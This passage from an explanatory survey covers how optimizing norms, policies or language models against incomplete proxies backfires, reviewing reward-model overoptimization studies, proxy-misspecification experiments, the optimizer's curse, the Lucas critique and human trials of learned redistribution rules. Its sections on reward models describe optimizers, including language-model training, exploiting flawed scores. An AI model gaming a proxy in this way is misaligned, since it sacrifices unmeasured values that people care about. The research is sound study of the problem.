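The same applies to norms with rewards or fines. Suppose a parking warden also helps children across the road, and the council pays a bonus for each fine. A search that sets the bonus to maximize compliance with the parking rules will set it too high, because the score doesn't count the warden's neglect of the crossing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's results suggest that the council could restrict what the warden may do instead of paying for fines, or give the two tasks to different people.

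### An example with four values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an optimizer whose objective includes only some of the things people care about. Its example is a system that recommends content, but the same formulas work for a town. Suppose the town cares equally about equality, fairness, privacy and neighbourliness, so its true aim is to maximize the sum of their four levels. Because all four draw on limited resources, the sum of the squares of their levels cannot exceed 100, and no level can fall below zero.

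The town measures only equality and fairness, and uses their sum as the proxy. Equality and fairness both start at 1, while privacy and neighbourliness start at 7.

| Equality and fairness (each) | Privacy and neighbourliness (each) | Proxy | True aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

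Optimizing the proxy helps at first, because equality and fairness are so low that small sacrifices elsewhere raise them a lot. The true aim peaks at 20 and then declines while the proxy continues to rise, a decline called overoptimization. The last 1% of the proxy, from 14 to 14.1, lowers the true aim by almost 2 points, about a third of the total loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute ends up at its minimum. They also prove that, under conditions such as diminishing returns, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off if an unmeasured attribute can fall far enough. These results assume that the attributes compete for resources. If better enforcement did not reduce privacy, for example, leaving privacy out of the score would do no harm.

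### Measuring overoptimization in machine learning

The most precise measurements come from language models. Developers often train these with a reward model, which learns from comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model so they could compute the true score at any time. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then optimized answers against the proxies.

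In the simplest method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score then follows

R = d × (α - β × d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. α measures the initial gain, and β measures how quickly that gain turns into a loss. The score peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α / β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using n up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data improved gold scores.

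Simple noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the noise were independent of the gold score and both were normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that don't train a separate reward model.

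*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000, would raise the gain by only 41%. For the smallest proxy, the logarithm without the square root fits about equally well, but either way extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. The paper's theory also implies that the allowed KL divergence should grow only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

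The problem also occurs when the proxy is a written list of criteria, which is closer to how a rule-maker might score norms. In one medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. In a science run, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

A rise followed by a fall is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy with the same error everywhere still ranks all options correctly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that further optimization can be merely useless or harmful, depending on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. Limiting grades to between -1 and 1, as Montes and Sierra do, doesn't rule out extreme gaps, because the harm that a grade overlooks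 has no such limit.

### The closest test with rules

Pan and colleagues trained an AI policymaker to set social distancing rules in a simulated epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day, it could tighten, relax or keep the rules, which had five levels of strictness. The true objective combined health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy used in training left out political cost.

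Policymakers with larger neural networks scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. They tightened the rules early, which kept both hospital use and average strictness low. But this meant imposing strict rules when the public saw few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues considered politically damaging.

One study tested nine proxies in four environments, including traffic and blood sugar control. Five of the proxies led to a lower true reward, and for four of these, the drop was sudden as the networks grew. Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, so a good correlation is not enough to make a proxy safe. Some errors, such as giving health too little weight in the epidemic environment, did not lower the true reward.

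### What carries over to norm systems

None of these experiments optimized a fixed set of norms, and the tax society doesn't show overoptimization either. The equality norms neglect fairness but still score higher on it than no norms at all. Fairness may have peaked earlier in the search and then declined, but Montes and Sierra report only the final result. They could check this by recording the fairness score of the best norm system in each generation of the search that optimized for equality.

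The amount of selection, at least, is comparable to that in the tests by Gao and colleagues. The genetic algorithm can examine at most 50,000 norm systems, and picking the best of that many random ones corresponds to a KL divergence of 9.8. Gao and colleagues' strongest best-of-n test reached about 10. The genetic algorithm probably selects more strongly than random sampling because it builds on the best systems it has found.

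The proxies are less comparable, because a reward model can make strange mistakes on answers unlike those it learned from, whereas the Gini index is an exact formula. The index's main weakness is that it leaves things out, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is the better guide for the tax society. The results on reward models become more relevant when a program learns the measure of a value from people's comparisons. If the rule from Aouad and colleagues carries over, 1,000 comparisons would support a divergence of about 7, which is too little to justify picking the best of 50,000 norm systems.

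The form of the norms probably matters too. Norms defined by twelve fixed numbers leave fewer ways to exploit a bad measure than a neural network that sets new tax rates every year. Pan and colleagues' findings on larger networks are consistent with this.

### Remedies

The table shows how several remedies would work in the example with four values.

| What the town does | True aim |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 16 |
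| Maximizes the two measured values | 14.1 |
| Measures three values and maximizes their sum | 17.3 |
| Keeps both unmeasured values at 7 | 16 |
| Keeps both unmeasured values at 4 or above | 19.7 |
| Stops at 90% of the highest possible proxy score | 18.9 |
| Regularly reviews which values need more attention | 20 |

**Several proxies.** Measuring a third value makes full optimization better than doing nothing, although the fourth value still falls to zero. Additional proxies help only if they capture something the existing ones miss. For example, neither the Gini index nor the income share of the richest tenth shows who the rich are. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which combining several reward models reduced but did not eliminate overoptimization. Pan and colleagues suggest optimizing for a range of possible objectives, which may prevent the policy from fitting one set of measures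 too closely.

**Constraints.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the unmeasured values stay constant, every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the example, however, the town already uses all its resources, so no gain is possible this way. Requiring a minimum level of the unmeasured values works much better, and checking it takes only a rough measurement. In the tax society, the rule-maker could require that no law-abiding agent's wealth falls below a set level, but the rule-maker has to know what needs protecting.

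Stopping early enough to give up the last 10% of the proxy avoids most of the loss in the example, but a real rule-maker can't see where the true aim peaks. Gao and colleagues could see it only because they had a gold model. They also found that a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. The search by Montes and Sierra stops at an alignment of 0.9, but they chose this threshold without evidence about where further gains become harmful. A council could ask residents to compare norm systems from different stages of the search, but it would need to ask often because Pan and colleagues observed sudden drops.

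A rule-maker can choose at random from the top-scoring 10% of a set of ordinary options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016), which Pan and colleagues cite, develops this idea. If a hidden harm averages 1 unit across all the ordinary options, it can average at most 10 units across the top-scoring tenth. This limit is useful only if the ordinary options are mostly harmless. Tax codes already in use in similar towns might qualify, but random settings of the 12 numbers in the tax society would not.

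Montes and Sierra advise designers to examine the optimal norms, reconsider the parameters and the measures of the values, and repeat the search until the results are acceptable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support this advice with a proof that regular updates guarantee improvement if the proxy always contains the values that currently matter most, changes are slow, and the optimizer doesn't waste resources. In the example, the town would optimize equality and fairness until all four values were equally urgent, and then stop. If the optimizer might waste resources, the only safe choice is to stop immediately.

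Each additional review probably helps less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes diminishing gains from retraining reward models on new feedback. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for this case in which the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two.

Montes and Sierra recommend Shapley values and compatibility scores for inspection, but these tools cover only values the designer has already defined, so they would not reveal that the fairness norms impoverish law-abiding agents. Plots of each agent's wealth do show this, so a rule-maker should look at what happens to individuals as well as the scores. Pan and colleagues tried to automate part of the inspection by comparing new policies with a trusted one. One detector reached 88% on the epidemic task,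 where guessing would score 50%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

A designer who redesigns and repeats the search until the results look acceptable is also selecting norms for how they look to one person, and some may have flaws that are hard to see. It would help to show the final norms to people who took no part in the redesign, including some who would have to live under them.

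## Do norms tuned in simulation work outside it?

Even if a formula measures a value perfectly, a simulator can give a norm system the wrong score. The score is an average over a limited number of runs, so it depends partly on chance, though more runs reduce this effect. The simulated people may also behave differently from real ones, which more runs can't correct.

### Lucky scores

Montes and Sierra estimate each alignment from 500 runs. Grades between -1 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 1, so the average has a standard error of at most 1/√500, or about 0.045. An error of this size usually does little harm when there is only one norm system to score, but it matters more when a search picks the best of many estimates.

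Suppose 100 norm systems all have a true alignment of 0.70, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average, so the selected system will seem to score about 0.75. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest one is probably too high because it was selected for being the highest. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

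The effect is weaker if the candidates really differ in quality, since a mediocre norm system then needs more luck to score highest. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected an error in the simulation behind some of their numbers, but the pattern stayed the same.

As a genetic algorithm runs, its candidates become more alike, so chance plays a growing part in which ones it selects. Montes and Sierra point out that with elitism, the best alignment never falls from one generation to the next. This is true of the estimated alignment if the algorithm keeps old scores. The true alignment can still fall when a worse norm system scores higher than a better one by chance, and the worse system then stays at the top because the algorithm keeps its score.

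Luck probably had little effect on the fairness norms' score of 0.93. If each of the ten evaders independently had a 96.5% chance of ending up in the poorest group, the standard error would be about 0.005, and the best of 100 equally good candidates would score only 0.013 above its true value. Luck is more likely to inflate the best score when simulations take so much compute that the search can run only a few per candidate, such as the two per constitution in the search by Kumar, Saito and colleagues.

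The rule-maker can correct the winner's inflated score by simulating the winner again with new random numbers and reporting only the new average. This average has no upward bias because the choice didn't depend on it, and with 10,000 runs its standard error is at most 0.01. If the rule-maker rescores several finalists and picks the best, a smaller upward bias returns, and the final score requires another set of runs.

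Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. In a simple version,

adjusted score = average + (estimate - average) × T² / (T² + S²).

The average covers all candidates, T is the standard deviation of their true scores, and S is the standard error of each estimate. If T and S are both 0.02 and the candidates average 0.70, an estimate of 0.77 becomes 0.735. This adjustment helps when further runs require too much computation, but the rule-maker has to estimate T.

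### The Lucas critique

Fresh runs still use the same simulated people. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained why people's past behaviour can be a poor guide to a new policy. The economic models of the time had the form

next state = F(current state, policy, θ, chance).

θ stands for numbers such as the share of extra income that people spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, then simulated other policies with the same θ. Lucas objected that θ results from people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy can therefore change θ. This objection is known as the Lucas critique.

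One of his examples is consumption. Suppose people spend a share k of their permanent income, which is roughly the income they expect in the long run. Their actual income also has a temporary part. In past data, an extra euro of income goes with extra spending of

k × (variance of permanent income) / (variance of permanent income + variance of temporary income).

If k is 0.9 and permanent income accounts for three quarters of the variance in income, an extra euro of income goes with 68 cents of extra spending. If the government then starts making irregular one-off payments, and permanent income accounts for only a quarter of the variance, the figure falls to 23 cents. A simulator that still used 68 cents would overestimate the extra spending threefold, although people's preferences had not changed.

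A model can forecast well and still have this problem. Lucas noted that forecasters regularly refitted their models and adjusted them after recent errors. Models updated this way can follow gradual changes in behaviour without being able to predict the effect of a new policy. Similarly, a traffic simulator that accurately predicts next week's parking under the current fine may be wrong about the effect of doubling the fine.

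The tax society of Montes and Sierra is an extreme case, since its evaders would behave the same way under any norms. Agents that learn, like those of the AI Economist, can respond to each new tax, but the designer has to give them goals, and real people may have different ones. The designer can instead train neural networks to imitate people. These networks can pick up habits and biases that nobody thought to program, but they learn from behaviour under old rules.

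Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep mechanism design* that models that imitate people's behaviour and models that infer their goals can both perform poorly outside the data they learned from. Imitation can miss a shift from one equilibrium to another, such as the jump in telephone ownership once enough people have a telephone. Inferring goals is also difficult, because several goals may fit the same behaviour. For example, drivers who obey a no-stopping rule may fear the fine or may simply not want to stop there.

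### Simulated taxes with human taxpayers

The 2020 version of the AI Economist includes a test with people. Zheng and colleagues recruited US participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Groups of four collected materials and built houses for five minutes under each of four tax systems, in random order: no taxes, the US rates, the Saez taxes, and a learned schedule with its highest rates on middle incomes. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their after-tax income and their effort in the game.

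Zheng and colleagues chose a tax schedule that was learned in simulation and worked well with simulated agents, then used it with people without retraining it. They divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three because people produced less than the agents. They also mention that planners with very random policies transferred less well, so earlier trials with people may have influenced which schedule they chose.

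| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58 | 57 |
| Episodes analysed | 51 of 57 | 60 of 68 |
| Reported measure | equality × productivity | average utility, with more weight on poorer participants |
| Learned taxes significantly better than | no taxes | no taxes, US rates and Saez taxes |

These results are encouraging but not strong. Each measure is reported for only one batch, so it is unclear whether either result held in both. The statistical test for the first batch treats participants as separate observations even though everyone in an episode shares the same score, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. The analysis of the second batch avoids this problem by comparing groups, but there were at most 17 groups.

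Zheng and colleagues also dropped episodes with total production below 1,000 coins, because some participants had lost their connection or hadn't moved. A tax that discouraged work could also cause low production, so this rule might hide that effect.

The human economy had no trading, because Zheng and colleagues couldn't find an interface that people could use easily. In the simulation, part of the learned taxes' advantage over the Saez taxes came from more trade between skilled and less skilled agents, an effect the trial could not test.

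People also did things the trained agents didn't, such as blocking others from resources or trapping them in corners. A rule-maker who had seen only the simulation would have had no reason to consider a norm against blocking. Zheng and colleagues explicitly don't endorse using the learned schedule in the real economy.

### A redistribution rule that people voted for

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used human data from the start. In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. One player always receives 10 coins per round. The other three each receive the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group.

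Koster and colleagues compared their learned rule with three others. The table shows how each of the four rules would divide the fund if one player with 10 coins contributed 5 and three players with 4 coins each contributed everything. The last column gives the share of votes the learned rule received against each of the other rules in the experiment.

| Rule | Basis for each player's share | Payment to the richer player | Payment to each other player | Votes for the learned rule |
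|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | fraction of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5% |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in this example puts in 5 coins and gets back 3.9, so contributing loses money. In the experiment, richer players' contributions stayed flat under this rule while poorer players quickly learned to contribute.

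To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues repeated four steps:

1. Record people playing the game under various rules.
2. Train neural networks, called virtual players, to imitate how people contribute and vote.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find a rule that wins as many of the virtual players' votes as possible.
4. Test the rule with new people, and add their games to the data.

In the main test, participants played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use in a further paid block. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes, so participants had no reason to vote strategically. The learned rule won all three comparisons overall. In the most unequal groups, though, it got 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is not a reliable difference. (The vote totals add up to 3,260, but the paper gives 2,508 participants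 for this experiment, so at least one of these counts is wrong or covers different groups.)

To test whether the human data mattered, Koster and colleagues trained a second rule the same way, but with simulated players who maximized their own earnings. Of 736 new participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. In groups with equal coins, the two rules did about equally well. In the unequal groups, the rule trained on imitations won about 60% of the votes. The other rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, so the richer one soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less.

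This is good evidence that the choice of simulated people can change which rule an optimizer finds, and that assuming they are self-interested can lead to a worse rule. It doesn't show that imitation is always better, since the virtual players had learned from the same game that people played in the test.

Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund as referees, and paid them 2 pounds per vote. In groups where the poorer players had 4 coins, 63.3% of 244 new participants preferred the learned rule to these referees, who responded less than the rule did to how much players had contributed. The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins.

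The votes measure which rule people in the game preferred, not whether it was fair. Each unequal group had three poorer players and one richer player. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest adding minority protections to the objective.

### Keeping a common resource alive

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which past decisions limit what a rule can do later. Four players depend on a pool of 200 units. Each round, the rule hands out units, and players choose how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool cannot hold more than 200. If the rule hands out all 200, players must return about 143 to refill the pool and can keep the other 57. If the pool runs out, nobody receives anything more.

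Koster and colleagues trained virtual players on several hundred games that people had played under different mixtures of two rules. The equal rule gives everyone the same amount. The proportional rule gives more to players who returned more in the previous round. A learning program then looked for a rule that maximized the total the virtual players kept.

The first experiment had 640 new participants, with 40 groups under each rule. The Gini index is for the total that each player kept.

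| Rule | Games with an active player after 40 rounds | Games with all four players still active | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | probably 55% | just over 0.2 |

The paper gives the 55% as a share of the 26 surviving games, but no whole number of games out of 26 makes 55%. The figure matches 22 of all 40 games. Players kept about 150% more in total under the learned rule than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. The equal and mixed rules have a low Gini index largely because everyone ended up with little.

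Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing receives nothing in the next round and can never recover. The learned rule also excluded such players, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then allocated them a generous amount. It shared more equally when the pool was full.

Koster and colleagues turned this pattern into a simpler rule that they could explain to people. It mixes equal and proportional sharing, and the weight on equal sharing is

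w = (R / 200)²²,

where R is the size of the pool. Sharing is completely equal at 200 units, 32% equal at 190 and only 10% equal at 180. They chose the exponent by testing many values on the virtual players.

In a second experiment, players kept about as much under the simple rule as under the learned one, and shared it more equally. The virtual players had predicted this without any data on the simple rule. This is the kind of test needed to answer the Lucas critique, because it checks predictions under a rule absent from the training data. The test was fairly easy, however, because the training games already covered many fixed mixtures of equal and proportional sharing.

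Koster and colleagues then retrained the virtual players with data from 453 further groups and used these players to train a new rule. People kept more under the new rule than under the simple one, but the amounts were less equal. They clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The instructions probably contributed to this preference, because they explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the goal of the new one.

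In a final experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row under either the new learned rule or the proportional rule. The total that players kept rose from the first game to the third under the learned rule and fell under the proportional one. The learned rule therefore worked better as people adapted to it, at least over three games. Simulations predicted that games under the original learned rule could last 271 rounds on average, but people never played that long.

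The table compares what each project took from people with what came from simulation.

| Source | Taken from human data | Found in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | scale of the income brackets | tax rates |
| Koster and colleagues (2022) | how virtual players contribute and vote | redistribution rule |
| Koster and colleagues (2025) | how much virtual players return | allocation rule and the exponent 22 |

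The results of Koster and colleagues are more convincing because their simulated people were built from human data and their samples were much larger. The 4,952 participants in the 2025 study all came from the United Kingdom or the United States, and Koster and colleagues collected no demographic data, so the rules may work differently for other groups. Small payments in an online game are also very different from a tax on someone's salary.

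### Can language models stand in for people?

Recruiting thousands of participants is expensive, so some researchers use language models as simulated people. *LLM Economist* proposes testing policies on such populations long before real-world use. Its simulation reproduces the known trade-off between equality and efficiency, and majorities in it exploit minorities. But language models are trained on text that describes these patterns, so reproducing them is weak evidence that the simulated workers would respond realistically to an unfamiliar tax. The simulation also assumes that workers' skills never change and that they adjust their hours within the same tax year.

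Comparing predictions with later events is more informative. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) does this with PolicyCast, which gives a language model the text of a policy, earlier events and profiles of the parties involved, all from before the decision. The paper then compares three kinds of predictions with labels collected afterwards.

A single prompt covering all the parties consistently predicted better than separate agents for each party with GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Examples of earlier policies with known results also helped more than detailed profiles. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so newer models might give different results.

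The paper also cites research in which networks of language-model agents drifted towards consensus while real people continued to disagree. A simulation with this bias would make a controversial norm look more acceptable than it is. Backtests can also mislead, because the model may have read about the outcome of a decision during training, even if the prompt contains only information from before it.

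Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, make a language model the policymaker in six dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) simulators, in which households and firms typically plan ahead in an economy hit by random shocks. Dubey and colleagues judge the model's policies by their simulated consequences instead of how reasonable they sound, and test whether the policies transfer from one simulator to another. Success in several simulators would show that a policy doesn't depend on the quirks of one, but all six are DSGE simulators and may share mistakes.

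None of this shows that a population of language models responds to a new norm as people do. A direct test would have language models play the games of Koster and colleagues and compare their contributions and votes with the human players'. The human data should be unpublished, so that the results can't be in the models' training data.

### Making the results more reliable

**Calibration** means adjusting a simulator until it matches observed behaviour. Because of the Lucas critique, the best check is whether the simulator predicts the effects of a rule change that the designer did not use for the adjustment. If the parking fine once rose from 40 to 60 euros, the council could fit its simulated drivers to data from before the rise and test whether they respond to it as real drivers did. Success would be good evidence that the simulator can predict the effects of a 70-euro fine, but weaker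 evidence that it can predict the effects of replacing fines with bollards.

A rule-maker can also collect new data as the rules improve. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a method that starts with a random redistribution rule, records how people play and vote under it, trains virtual players on the data and uses them to find a better rule. The process then repeats with the new rule, so the virtual players have data on rules close to the one under consideration. After about seven rounds, the rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

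**Varied models** show whether a result depends on one assumption about behaviour. Suppose the council scores three plans for the school gate with three different models of drivers:

| Plan | Drivers weigh the expected fine | Drivers copy each other | Drivers double-park around the corner | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High fine | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Lower fine and a warden | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
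| Drop-off bay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

A council that used only the first column would choose the high fine, although it fails badly if drivers double-park. The average favours the warden. **Robust optimization** chooses the plan with the best result in the least favourable model:

N\* = arg max over N of the minimum over m of Algn(N, V, m),

where m is a model of the drivers. Here it selects the drop-off bay.

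This choice is cautious, but it depends heavily on which models are included. If the council added a model in which few drivers use the bay, and the plans scored 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 in it, robust optimization would switch to the warden, so one implausible model can decide the result. A less extreme criterion is to minimize the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a plan's score and the best plan's score in the same model. In the original table, the warden's largest regret is 0.2, compared with 0.4 for each of the other plans, so the warden seems the most sensible choice unless the council has a good reason to fear the worst case. None of these criteria helps if every model leaves out the same behaviour.

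People may also try to exploit a learned rule. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that neither the rules nor the process that produces them is guaranteed to withstand strategic behaviour. Residents may behave differently during a trial if they know that their conduct will determine a permanent fine. Testing a norm beforehand against simulated agents trained to abuse it could reveal some weaknesses.

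Staged trials start with a few streets or volunteers and expand only if the results hold up. The council should publish the simulator's prediction before the trial, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards. The trial would need about 900 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 80% to 85%, and more if drivers on the same street influence each other.

Small trials can also miss effects that appear only when the new rule applies to everyone. If the council bans stopping on one street, drivers may move to the next, which they can't do once the ban covers the whole neighbourhood. Trials should last long enough for people to adapt, since the results of the 2025 common-pool study changed between the first game and the third. Koster and colleagues suggest looking for applications where experiments are safe, such as queues in an amusement park or incentives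 in online communities.

### Has anyone put these norms into force?

No government or organization appears to have adopted a value-aligned norm system produced by these methods. Tacchetti and colleagues describe research on learned social and economic rules as largely at the proof-of-concept stage, and note that researchers don't consider them ready for use. Montes and Sierra say their tax society doesn't reliably reflect real tax policy. Koster and colleagues call their 2022 method a way to research and design policies, and want elected representatives to remain responsible for carrying them out.

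Economists have designed other kinds of rules that are already in use, for running auctions and for matching donated organs with patients and students with schools. Some of these rules have been proved to give participants no reason to misstate their preferences, under strong assumptions about how participants behave. Most norms for a town or an economy have no such proof, so the case for adopting them has to come from trials with people.
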